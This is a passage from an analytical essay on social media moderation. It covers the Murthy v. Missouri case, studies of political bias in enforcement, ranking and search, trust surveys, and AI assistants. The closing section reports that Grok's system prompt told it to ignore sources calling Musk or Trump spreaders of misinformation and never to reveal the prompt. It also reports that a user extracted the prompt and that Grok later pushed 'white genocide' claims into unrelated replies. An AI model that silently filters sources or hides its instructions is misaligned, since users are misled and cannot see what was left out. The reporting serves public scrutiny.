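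The majority in the Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) read the record differently. It noted that platforms had restricted similar posts before these officials contacted them, and had sometimes told the White House that a post broke no rule. It also said that many of the trial judge's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous". For example, the judge had cited a streamlined process for "censorship requests" at Twitter, but the exchange behind that finding was about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, not Covid.

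The two opinions conflict on why Facebook banned the claim that Covid was man-made. The majority noted that Facebook announced its wider Covid rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Alito quoted internal messages in which Facebook staff blamed "tense conversations with the new Administration", and an executive who said the company had been under pressure "from the administration and others". The executive may have misremembered the order of events, or Facebook may have acted on pressure it expected. In his public explanation, Rosen had mentioned only health organisations.

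By six votes to three, the Court reversed an appeals court ruling against the officials and sent the case back, because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Because these plaintiffs had sued officials instead of platforms and wanted an order covering future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that an official's actions would soon lead a platform to restrict at least one of them.

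Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against mask and vaccine mandates, came closest to establishing standing, but Facebook had begun reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacts, and those contacts had subsided by the time she sued. The majority accepted that the government had played a role in at least some moderation decisions, but did not decide whether the appeals court had used the right test for when persuasion becomes coercion. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in Stanford Law School's *The Supreme Court's Jawboning Decision* that the majority was following a strict precedent on standing that Alito himself had written.

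The test is particularly hard to meet when moderation is hidden. The majority faulted Hines for not saying when her posts were fact-checked, and the two states for not saying when Facebook acted against a legislator's post. Some of these gaps may have been the lawyers' fault, but a user who doesn't know that a platform demoted a post can't show that the demotion followed an official's email.

Two months after the ruling, Zuckerberg sent Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, a letter that gave the critics a more useful quotation than anything in the ruling (Meta, 2024). He wrote that senior Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months to censor certain COVID-19 content", including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not having been more outspoken about it. He also wrote that "it was our decision whether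 or not to take content down", and described the FBI's warning about the Biden family as a separate matter. In a letter to the White House, the Republican congresswoman Nancy Mace (2024) quoted the passage about pressure but not the one saying the decision was Meta's. Zuckerberg had a motive to share the blame, since he was writing to a committee that had been investigating his company, but the emails support his description of the officials' tone.

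The White House replied the next day, according to KSL NewsRadio's *White House responds to Zuckerberg's letter* (2024). It said it had encouraged responsible behaviour during a deadly pandemic and that companies should make their own choices about what they publish. Defenders of such contacts also point out that platforms need information only governments have. Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press argued that officials should be free to give companies facts about foreign interference or threats of violence. Roth said the FBI staff he had dealt with acted with integrity.

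This defence is stronger for some of the contacts than for others. When CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, passed reports of election misinformation to platforms, it usually told them it would neither reward nor punish them for how they responded. Flaherty and Slavitt gave no such assurance. Roth supported limits on how government employees may press companies to moderate posts, and more openness about dealings between the two.

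The lawsuit ended in a court-approved settlement in March 2026 that bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove or demote protected speech. The agencies may still share information and say publicly that a post is wrong, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The encyclopedia calls the ban permanent, but Particle News reports that it lasts ten years. Particle News also reports that the ban protects only the plaintiffs and officials of the two states, and that the settlement involves no admission of wrongdoing. The agreement does not name the FBI or the White House staff who wrote the harshest emails.

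In *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!*, from the Louisiana Attorney General's Office, the attorney general presented the settlement as a victory over "Biden-era coercion tactics" and gave the laptop story as an example. But Donald Trump was president when Twitter blocked that story, and the FBI was part of his administration. The settlement is also weak evidence about what happened in 2021, because by 2026 Trump was in charge of the government side of the case and had already condemned his predecessor's conduct in an executive order.

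### Meta and YouTube change course

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, which users write. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. But Facebook itself made both of the decisions described above. It demoted the laptop story before any fact-checker had replied, and it banned the claim about Covid's origin under its own rule. Even when fact-checkers did rate a post false, Facebook decided the penalty.

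Meta made the announcement two weeks before Trump returned to office. When asked whether the company was responding to his threats against it, Trump answered "probably". Zuckerberg had written the previous August that Meta should not compromise its standards under pressure from any administration "in either direction". He may have believed for years that the rules were too strict, and Meta had begun to question its Covid policy in 2022 (Fortune, 2022). But conservatives had suspected political pressure behind the old policy, and people who disliked the new one could now suspect the same, with no internal emails to check.

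YouTube went further towards compensating the people it had penalised. In September 2025 lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, told Jordan's committee that creators could return if YouTube had closed their channels for repeatedly breaking Covid or election rules that it had since dropped. They also complained that Biden administration officials had pressed the company over videos that broke no rules. The pilot programme that opened the next month, four years after YouTube had closed some of the channels, let eligible creators apply for a new channel but did not restore their old one or its subscribers.

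## Unequal enforcement and the belief in political bias

When Zuckerberg called Meta's fact-checkers politically biased in January 2025, many users already agreed. Large majorities of Americans have told the Pew Research Center that platforms probably censor political views. The charge of bias can mean three things. A rule is biased if it prohibits what one side tends to post and allows comparable conduct by the other. Enforcement is biased if the platform punishes the same conduct more often or more harshly when it comes from one side. Outcomes are unequal if one side receives more penalties, whatever the reason. Critics tend to start with unequal outcomes, which they can partly see, and conclude that the rule or its enforcement must be biased. Companies tend to answer that they enforce their rules evenly, but even if they do, the rules themselves may be biased.

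### One rule applied to two groups

Suppose a platform has one rule and two groups of 10,000 users each, and that 2% of users in group A and 6% in group B break the rule. The platform's software catches 80% of violators in both groups and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who break the rule | 200 | 600 |
| Violators caught (80%) | 160 | 480 |
| Users who keep the rule | 9,800 | 9,400 |
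| Innocent users flagged (1%) | 98 | 94 |
| Total sanctioned | 258 | 574 |
| Innocent share of those sanctioned | 38% | 16% |

The platform sanctions 2.2 times as many people in group B as in group A, yet people who behave alike have the same chance of being sanctioned. For an innocent user in either group, that chance is 1%. More accurate software would make the outcome less equal. If it stopped flagging innocent people altogether, the platform would sanction 160 people in A and 480 in B, or three times as many.

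Group A could also complain, since 38% of its sanctioned members did nothing wrong, compared with 16% in B. If a system flags some innocent people and has the same error rates for both groups, the group with fewer violators will always have a higher share of innocent people among its sanctioned members.

Members of group B see the platform punish far more of their own side, and 94 of those punished can truthfully say that they broke no rule. On a hypothetical second platform, only 2% of group B break the rule, but the software wrongly flags 4.2% of B's innocent users. It would catch 160 violators and flag about 414 innocent people, 574 in all. This second platform is badly biased against B, but its totals are the same as the first platform's. To tell the two apart, someone would need the removed posts, which the platform holds, to check how many of the 574 were innocent (16% on the first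 platform, 72% on the second).

The example also cannot show that the rule is neutral, because the 2% and 6% depend on what the rule prohibits. If the platform banned some equally harmful behaviour that was more common in group A, the ratio could reverse. The parties disagree even about whether to have a rule against misinformation. Democrats are about twice as likely as Republicans to want misinformation removed, according to *It's not just about facts*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers on a Science Advances study. The study attributes much of this gap to differences in values, not only to disagreement about what is true. A platform therefore chooses a policy that one party prefers whether or not it adopts such a rule, even if its enforcement is perfect.

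Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, borrow two formal tests from research on fairness in algorithms. The first, independence, requires the same chance of removal for both sides:

P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

The second, separation, requires this only among posts that are alike in the features that justify removal, such as hate speech. With J standing for those features, it becomes:

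P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

The worked example fails the independence test but passes the separation test. Separation is the better test of enforcement, but someone has to decide what belongs in J, and a biased choice can hide a biased rule.

### Removals and suspensions

The same three researchers, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, applied these ideas to YouTube in *Bias Misperceived* (2019). They compared January and June 2018 copies of 84,068 comments on 258 political videos, and counted comments missing from the later copy as moderated. More comments were missing from right-leaning videos, but comments on those videos also contained more swear words and slurs, and the videos had more dislikes. When the researchers compared comments that were alike in these features, in how extreme the channel was, and in whether fact-checkers had rated the video false, the difference between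 left and right disappeared.

The study has some weak points. The researchers could not tell whether YouTube, the uploader or the commenter had deleted a comment, and they recorded the politics of the video, not of the commenter. Matching on dislikes could also hide a political process, because if opponents organise to dislike and report conservative videos, the extra removals would appear justified. The researchers did simulate biased fact-checkers, and found that a slight bias would not change their result.

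The best-known evidence on suspensions comes from a Nature paper by Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). The study sampled 9,000 Twitter users in October 2020, half of whom had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what these users shared in the month before the election and checked nine months later which accounts had been suspended. Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

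The Trump group had also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for the study. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the researchers also collected ratings from 970 members of the public, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, to address the possible objection that fact-checkers lean left and mark conservative sites down. These raters scored some conservative outlets relatively well, including the New York Post and the Daily Mail, along with The New York Times. By the balanced ratings, the median user in the Trump group had still shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median user in the Biden group. The Republicans' ratings alone showed a gap in the same direction.

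This answers the objection about fact-checkers well, but it does not establish why Twitter suspended anyone. The researchers did not have Twitter's reasons, and the quality of someone's links is only a rough guide to whether they broke a rule. Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation, news consumption and content moderation* quotes the finding that political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension. This means that other traits predicted it too, and politics could still have had an effect.

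Twitter banned more than 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Banning misinformation tweeters improved online discourse* (Danelski, 2024) describes their owners as traffickers of false information, while David Broniatowski of George Washington University links them to the QAnon conspiracy movement. The ban fell within the nine months that Mosleh's team studied, so some of the gap in suspensions probably reflects an emergency decision about one movement rather than everyday enforcement. David Rand, a co-author of the study, says that the unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias. According to the study's summary, however, the analysis does not rule out bias, and the pattern might differ in another period.

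A later study used notes written by X users instead of relying on fact-checkers or links. Users can propose notes on misleading posts, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written 60% of the posts with proposed notes, and 70% of those whose notes met this requirement for agreement. If the imbalance came from Democrats targeting their opponents, the requirement should have reduced it. Posting volume doesn't explain the imbalance either, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample. Part of the gap may still come from how many people see the posts. If X's feed shows Republican posts to more people, more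 people can write and rate notes on them, and the researchers' adjustment for follower numbers would only partly account for that.

Together these studies make it likely that even-handed enforcement of misinformation rules would have penalised more conservatives than liberals in the United States in these years. They are weaker evidence that enforcement was even-handed, and researchers have found cases where it was not. ScienceUpFirst's *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* summarises a study in which Reddit's volunteer moderators showed political bias when removing comments. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of a debate group on Ravelry, a knitting site, where moderators were more likely to remove unpopular views, though the effect was very small.

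Some uneven enforcement comes from error. *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), published by Tech Policy Press, presents researchers' replies to the US Federal Trade Commission. It includes Broniatowski's finding that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. Facebook appears to have removed some pro-vaccine material under rules meant for vaccine-sceptical material, and Broniatowski reads the pattern as flawed enforcement instead of political bias. *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform “Censorship”?* (Macpherson, 2025), a review for the advocacy group Public Knowledge, concludes that the groups platforms most often penalise without good reason are racial and religious minorities, women and LGBTQ people, partly because software misreads cultural context. In the terms of the worked example, these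 groups have a false-positive rate above 1%.

### Which side ranking helps

Ranking can raise political posts as well as lower them, and the evidence on which posts it raises mostly points to an advantage for the right. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. The study tracked 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to mid-August 2020.

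For each party, the researchers calculated the share of users in each group who saw at least one of its tweets. They divided the ranked-feed share by the chronological share and subtracted one, so 0% means ranking made no difference and 100% means it doubled the party's reach. Every major party gained from ranking. In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained significantly more than the main party of the left; in Germany, the difference was not significant. In Canada, the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in Britain, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

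However, when the researchers looked at politicians individually, they found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because the party figure counts each reader only once. If the ranked feed shows one party's politicians to many different people and another's to the same people repeatedly, the first party's combined reach grows more, even if the average politician in each party gains equally.

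The researchers expect that their estimates are too low, because users with the chronological feed still saw tweets that people with the ranked feed had shared. A chronological feed is also not neutral, since it favours whoever posts most often. More importantly, the study does not explain the advantage. Andrew Guess of Princeton suggested to Tech Policy Press that conservative movements may have been better at using Twitter.

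Studies of the platform under Musk have produced similar findings. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used the feeds of real users from February 2023 and found that the algorithm gave right-leaning accounts more added visibility than left-leaning or neutral ones. It suggests that these accounts may have posted more agitating material or received attention from Musk himself, and that the algorithm probably did not favour them for their politics as such.

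Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. An AI model controlled each account, following one of 14 invented personalities. X's algorithmic feed showed both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts than its chronological feed did. Only right-leaning accounts saw fewer posts from the opposing side. Donald Trump had just won the election, so right-leaning posts may have been drawing unusual attention, and AI-run accounts may behave differently from people.

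Ranking may also change opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made users' political opinions more conservative. According to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right?*, the experiment had nearly 5,000 participants and the researchers ran it without X's help. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so the result may not apply to other platforms.

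A conservative on Twitter in 2020 could therefore have faced a higher risk of suspension while the ranked feed spread their party's tweets more widely. Suspended users find out when they try to post, but users get no notice when the algorithm promotes their side. This difference probably helps the belief in anti-conservative bias survive contrary evidence about ranking.

### Search rankings and voters

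Concern about search has centred on experiments that Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published in 2015. They reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) reports that the shift reached 80% in some demographic groups. In one of the 2015 experiments, which had more than 2,000 participants from all 50 US states, only 8.6% noticed the bias, and those who did shifted even further than the rest.

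Epstein and Li repeated the method on three subjects other than elections, with 1,137 people who said they had no strong views. Participants read a short summary of each side, gave their opinion, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine, and then gave their opinion again. The search engine listed 30 real web pages, ordered from most to least favourable to one side, in the reverse order, or with the two sides alternating. The number of people choosing the view that the ranking favoured rose by 25% on artificial intelligence, 31% on fracking, and 18% on whether people are born gay.

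These percentages are easy to misread. In the artificial intelligence experiment, 246 people saw biased rankings, and the number choosing the view the rankings favoured rose from 124 to 155. That is a 25% increase, but a net change of 31 people, or about 13 in every 100 participants. This is still a large effect for 15 minutes of reading.

The experiments show that an extreme ranking can influence people who know little about a subject, have no other source and answer questions immediately afterwards. Voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, television and the candidates, and nobody has shown that Google orders political results this way. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from the same line of research, cites evidence that the effects of repeated exposure to similar bias add up. This partly answers the objection that the experiments tested only single sessions, but the evidence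 also comes from simulated platforms.

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, an early version of a paper that Nature published in 2023, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) later studied what Google showed people during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the search results they saw. The researchers compared these with the results the volunteers clicked and the news sites they visited overall. They scored each site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

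In 2020 the average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.037 in the results Google showed them, about the distance between The Washington Post and The New York Times. The gap grew to 0.096 in the results they clicked and 0.134 in all their news browsing. The 2018 gaps were larger but followed the same order. Google showed the two sides similar news, and users chose more partisan sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) adds that the visitors who reached news sites through Google were more politically mixed than those who arrived other ways.

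This is good evidence that Google doesn't give each side its own version of the news. It is much weaker evidence on whether Google favours one party, because the gap would also be close to zero if everyone saw the same slanted results. Scoring whole sites also misses the slant of individual stories, and people who agree to install tracking software may not search like everyone else.

A newer audit, *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026), looked for a slant that all users would see. Before the 2024 elections, its bots sent neutral questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from five European countries and 15 US counties. In the US, 83% of the issues in Google's results were ones that mattered more to Republican voters. The other three search engines were more balanced. The study classed the economy as a Republican priority,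 although most voters care about it, and Google's share fell to 62% when the economy was excluded. In Europe, all four search engines mentioned the radical right more than any other political family.

The audit counted mentions, so a headline warning about a far-right party counted the same as one praising it. Its measure of bias also depended on the definition of a fair result, which could give parties equal space or space in proportion to their seats, poll ratings or news coverage. Damião and colleagues compared Google's results with past votes, polls and news coverage, and still found too many mentions of the far right in Europe. A supporter of a small party who expects equal space would find bias even in results that matched all three. Studies of slant in AI answers face the same difficulty in defining a fair result.

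## How far trust in platforms fell and what moderation explains

Most Americans suspected platforms of political censorship before researchers had published most of the audits described above. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked US adults four times how likely it is that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) gives the results, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

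| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, very or somewhat likely | 72% | 73% | 77% | 83% |
| Republicans, very or somewhat likely | 85% | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Democrats, very or somewhat likely | 62% | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Republicans, very likely | 54% | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Democrats, very likely | 20% | 19% | 21% | 25% |

The question is about motive as much as conduct. It doesn't cover whether the platform acted secretly or whether the respondent trusts it. Someone who answers "somewhat likely" may have only a mild suspicion, but 45% of adults chose "very likely" in 2024.

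Pew does not appear to have repeated the question since February 2024. *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (Eddy, Matsa and colleagues, 2026), a report on press freedom, found that "substantial shares" of adults think social media companies intentionally keep news from the public, but that is a different question. The 83% may be out of date, because a related complaint has become less common. The share of adults who said social media companies had too much power in politics rose from 72% in 2020 to 78% in 2024, then fell to 69% in June 2026 (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*, and Anderson's earlier figures). It fell most among Republicans, from 84% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, close to the Democrats' 69% (*Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power*, 2026, a local news report).

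### When the suspicion grew

Pew conducted its 2018 interviews between 29 May and 11 June, according to Fortune's *Do Facebook and Twitter Really Censor Political Views?* (2018). Vice's report on shadow banning at Twitter came out more than six weeks after the interviews ended, and Twitter blocked the New York Post's story two years after that. So the best-known disputes cannot have created the belief. Earlier ones may have contributed, such as the 2016 argument over Facebook's Trending Topics, but Pew has no figure from before 2018 for comparison.

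The 2020 survey took place in June, so the disputes over the laptop story and Covid's origin fall between the second and third surveys. The share of Republicans who thought censorship likely rose only two points between those surveys, though at 90% it had little room to rise. The share who thought it very likely had more room, and rose from 60% to 68%. In February 2024, more than a year after the Twitter Files showed that staff had limited named accounts, that share was 66%. Most Republicans who could be persuaded may already have been sure by then.

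Between 2020 and 2024, the belief that platforms censor political views spread mostly among Democrats, from 59% to 74%. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 may be one reason, but the share of Democrats who thought technology companies favoured conservatives rose only from 19% to 25% over the same period. In 2024 half of Democrats said the companies supported both sides equally, so some must think that platforms censor political views without favouring either party, which is a complaint about the companies' power more than about bias.

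### Trust in what people read there

Pew has also asked how much people trust the information they get from social media, and the answers do not show a lasting fall. In 2016, 34% of adults who used the internet had at least some trust in it. Among all adults, the share was 26% in November 2019 and had risen to 38% by September 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*. Pew has changed the question's wording over the years, which may explain some of the differences.

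Trust in information on social media can also change independently of trust in the companies that run it. Between August 2022 and September 2024, Republicans' trust in information from social media rose from 27% to 37%, while more than nine in ten of them still thought platforms probably censored political views. A person can trust the accounts they follow and still think the company hides others, so trust in information is a poor measure of trust in the company.

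People report less trust when asked about the companies themselves. Axios' *72% of Americans think social media sites intentionally censor political views* reports that in 2018, 72% of adults thought they could rarely, or only sometimes, count on big technology companies to do the right thing. Two years later, 66% had little or no confidence in social media companies to decide which posts to label as inaccurate, and Democrats were almost evenly split (Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints*). ArtsJournal's *New Research* summarises a Knight Foundation survey in which 84% trusted the companies "not much" or "not at all" to decide what people can post. Each figure measures a single point in time, so these surveys show that trust was low but not whether it had fallen.

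All of these surveys are American, and none covers search engines. Poushter, Smerkovich and colleagues surveyed people in 35 countries about the related subject of free expression, and found that a median of only 28% thought their country's media were completely free to report the news. Doubts about what reaches the public are clearly not confined to the United States, but this result cannot show whether people elsewhere lost trust in platforms.

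### Other reasons for distrust

Republicans lost trust in many sources of information during these years, including ones that could not remove their posts. The table shows the share of Republicans with at least some trust in information from each source.

| | Feb 2016 | Nov 2019 | June 2021 | Sept 2024 | March 2025 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news organisations | 70% | 49% | 35% | 40% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
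| Local news organisations | 79% | 74% | 66% | 66% | 75% | 64% | 69% |
| Social media sites | 32% | 22% | 19% | 37% | 45% | 37% | 37% |

Between November 2019 and June 2021, platforms blocked the Hunter Biden laptop story, banned claims that Covid was man-made and suspended accounts en masse after the attack on the Capitol. Republicans' trust in social media fell by three points over that period, compared with eight for local news and 14 for national news. Trust in social media had less room to fall because it started lower, but the comparison still suggests that something broader than moderation contributed to the decline.

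The recovery in early 2025 supports the same conclusion. Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking in January 2025, and by March Republicans' trust in social media was eight points higher than the previous September. But their trust in local news had risen by nine points and in national news by 13. Pew Research Center's *Republicans have become more likely since 2024 to trust information* notes that the increases coincided with Donald Trump's return to the White House. By September 2025 the gain for social media had disappeared. The survey therefore detected no lasting improvement after Meta's change of policy, though a question about social media in general might miss an improvement confined to Facebook.

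What politicians tell their supporters probably affects trust too. Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) described the claim of tech censorship as a right-wing argument that had become a mainstream belief. Between 2018 and 2020, the share of conservative Republicans who thought censorship very likely rose from 63% to 70%, while the views of moderate and liberal Republicans did not change significantly. Conservatives may have been listening to Trump, who accused Twitter of shadow banning in 2018. They may also have seen more of their allies suspended.

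Concern about press freedom shows more directly that such beliefs can depend on which party is in power. In 2026, 64% of Democrats and about three in ten Republicans were very or extremely concerned about restrictions on the press, whereas under President Biden Republicans were the more concerned, according to Noveck (2026), in *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions*. Politicians' accusations and platforms' conduct are hard to treat as separate causes, though. Trump's accusation of shadow banning was credible because Twitter really had hidden some Republicans from its search suggestions.

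People also make such accusations when moderation is done openly. Before Pew's June 2020 survey, Twitter had put visible labels on some of Trump's tweets, marking them as misleading, and some of his supporters called this censorship. *Free Speech Online* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of Americans know that the First Amendment restricts the government but not private social media companies. People who think it also binds these companies could see even an open and consistent removal as a violation of their rights.

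Privacy scandals are another possible explanation for the low trust. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Pew's first censorship survey began about ten weeks later, when people may have been more suspicious of the company. The scandal could help explain why so few people trusted technology companies that summer, but it doesn't easily explain why Republicans were 23 points more likely than Democrats to suspect censorship, since the leak affected users of both parties.

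### Anger at too little moderation

Some people distrust platforms for leaving too much up. In a 2019 survey that The Washington Times (2019) reported, 81% of Americans called inaccurate news on social media a problem and 69% said the same of censorship. In 2018, according to infoDOCKET (2018), 56% wanted technology companies to restrict false information even if this limited people's freedom to publish, but only 39% wanted the government to do so. Support for restrictions by companies reached 65% in 2023 and fell to 60% in 2025. *Online Censorship Losing Public Support* (2025), from the conservative Christian outlet The Washington Stand, emphasises the fall, although support was still higher than in 2018.

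Since 83% of adults suspected political censorship in 2024 and 60% supported restrictions on false information a year later, at least four in ten probably held both views. Someone can consistently want Facebook to remove false medical claims and think it uses the same power against opinions it dislikes. If a platform removed less, it would disappoint these people by leaving up false claims, but removing more would confirm their suspicion of censorship.

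Democrats and Republicans also disagree about labels. In June 2020, 73% of Democrats approved of labelling politicians' inaccurate posts, while 71% of Republicans disapproved. Dividing opinion by party is still a simplification, as Gallup and Knight Foundation (2022) sorted more than 10,000 Americans into six groups with different attitudes to internet reform. A general measure of trust could therefore fall because some people think a platform removed too much and others think it removed too little.

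Many people seem willing to accept removals if an independent body decides on them. In an earlier survey by the Knight Foundation, 81% liked the idea of independent bodies setting policy on disputed content, if they were diverse and transparent. However, it is easy to approve of an idea in a survey, and respondents did not have to live with a decision they disliked.

### Why users stayed

Distrust did not drive most people away from the platforms. According to the Pew Research Center, 68% of US adults used Facebook in 2018 and 70% did in 2026. Over the same period, YouTube use rose from 73% to 84% and Instagram use from 35% to 51%. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to suspect censorship, but they are also more likely to use Facebook, by 74% to 68%. These figures count anyone who ever uses a site, so they would miss people who cut back without quitting. Pew also changed how it collects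 the figures in 2023 and 2024.

The main reason is probably network effects, meaning that a service becomes more useful to each person as more people join. Someone who leaves Facebook loses its neighbourhood groups and contact with relatives who stay, and a rival with better rules can't replace these until enough of the same people move. YouTube has a similar advantage because its videos attract viewers, and that audience attracts more people to post videos.

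Trump's media company launched Truth Social as an alternative to the large platforms. In 2026 only 7% of Republicans used it, though 93% had said two years earlier that platforms probably censored political views. X has kept its users less well than Facebook, and the share of adults who use it fell from 24% in 2018 to 18% in 2026. People follow many strangers on X, and losing touch with strangers matters less to them than losing touch with family. The decline doesn't show what users thought of X's moderation, because Musk changed much else about the service.

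People also judge a company's effect on them separately from its effect on the country. In the 2018 survey that found so little trust in technology companies, 74% said the companies' effect on them personally was more good than bad. In 2024, 64% said social media had a mostly negative effect on the United States, though some of them presumably used it themselves.

Young adults rely on platforms more than they used to, even for news. The share of adults under 30 who regularly get news on TikTok rose from 9% in 2020 to 39% in 2026 (Matsa, 2026, *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok*). About half of this age group trust information from social media at least somewhat, roughly twice the share among people aged 65 and over, so many young adults both use platforms and trust what they read there. The gap between use and trust is wider among older users. Because so few users left over moderation,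 platforms probably had little commercial reason to explain their decisions better, and much of the pressure to do so came from politicians and courts.

### How much moderation can explain

The randomised trials described earlier reported effects on what people posted and on their political opinions, not on their trust in the company. Separating moderation's effect on trust from other causes would take a different kind of study. Researchers could follow the same people over several years, record what a platform did to their posts, and see whose trust changed. They could also tell a random half of a group of demoted users about the demotion, then ask the whole group how fair they thought the platform was.

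Pew may already have the data to do part of this work. It surveys a standing panel, and about 2,600 of the members still active in 2024 had joined before the first censorship survey. If enough of them answered the censorship question more than once, Pew could check whether people who came to believe that platforms censor lost trust before or after they formed that belief. The data would still not show what platforms had done to those people.

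Disputes over moderation probably turned some Republicans' suspicion into certainty between 2020 and 2022, but the existing figures don't support a stronger claim. The eight-point rise in "very likely" answers roughly indicates the size of this change, though politicians' accusations must account for part of it. We don't know how much secrecy contributed, because Pew's question doesn't distinguish silent demotions from public bans.

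## Hidden interventions in AI assistants

Three disputes over AI assistants in 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence of whether users mind secrecy more than the intervention itself, though this evidence comes from users' posts and news reports, not surveys. The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the most useful. Anthropic restricted several subjects in that product and told users about every restriction except one.

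### Grok's system prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk called it "maximally truth-seeking". When users asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it often named Musk or Donald Trump. Within days, Grok's search instructions included a line telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Its answers could then leave out those sources without any sign that something was missing.

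The only account of the motive comes from xAI. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who wrote that an employee had added the line without asking anyone else at the company, thinking it would help.

xAI did not stop users from getting Grok to reveal its system prompt. Around 23 February a user who posts as Wyatt Walls shared screenshots of the line, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Babuschkin replied that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved. He blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

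Babuschkin also presented the discovery as proof that leaving prompts open works. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said the instruction was only meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

In April The Decoder again asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, and this time Grok answered that it was difficult to say. xAI said it had not changed the prompt, so The Decoder suspected that xAI had changed Grok another way, such as by further training. But The Decoder ran only a few tests, Grok's answers vary, and a routine update could have had the same effect. Users had no way to find out, because publishing a prompt doesn't show how a model was trained. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes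 after racist responses* (2025), Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about its other methods.

The next incident was much easier to notice. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had repeatedly promoted. One person who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about the killing of white farmers. Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, documented the replies the same day.

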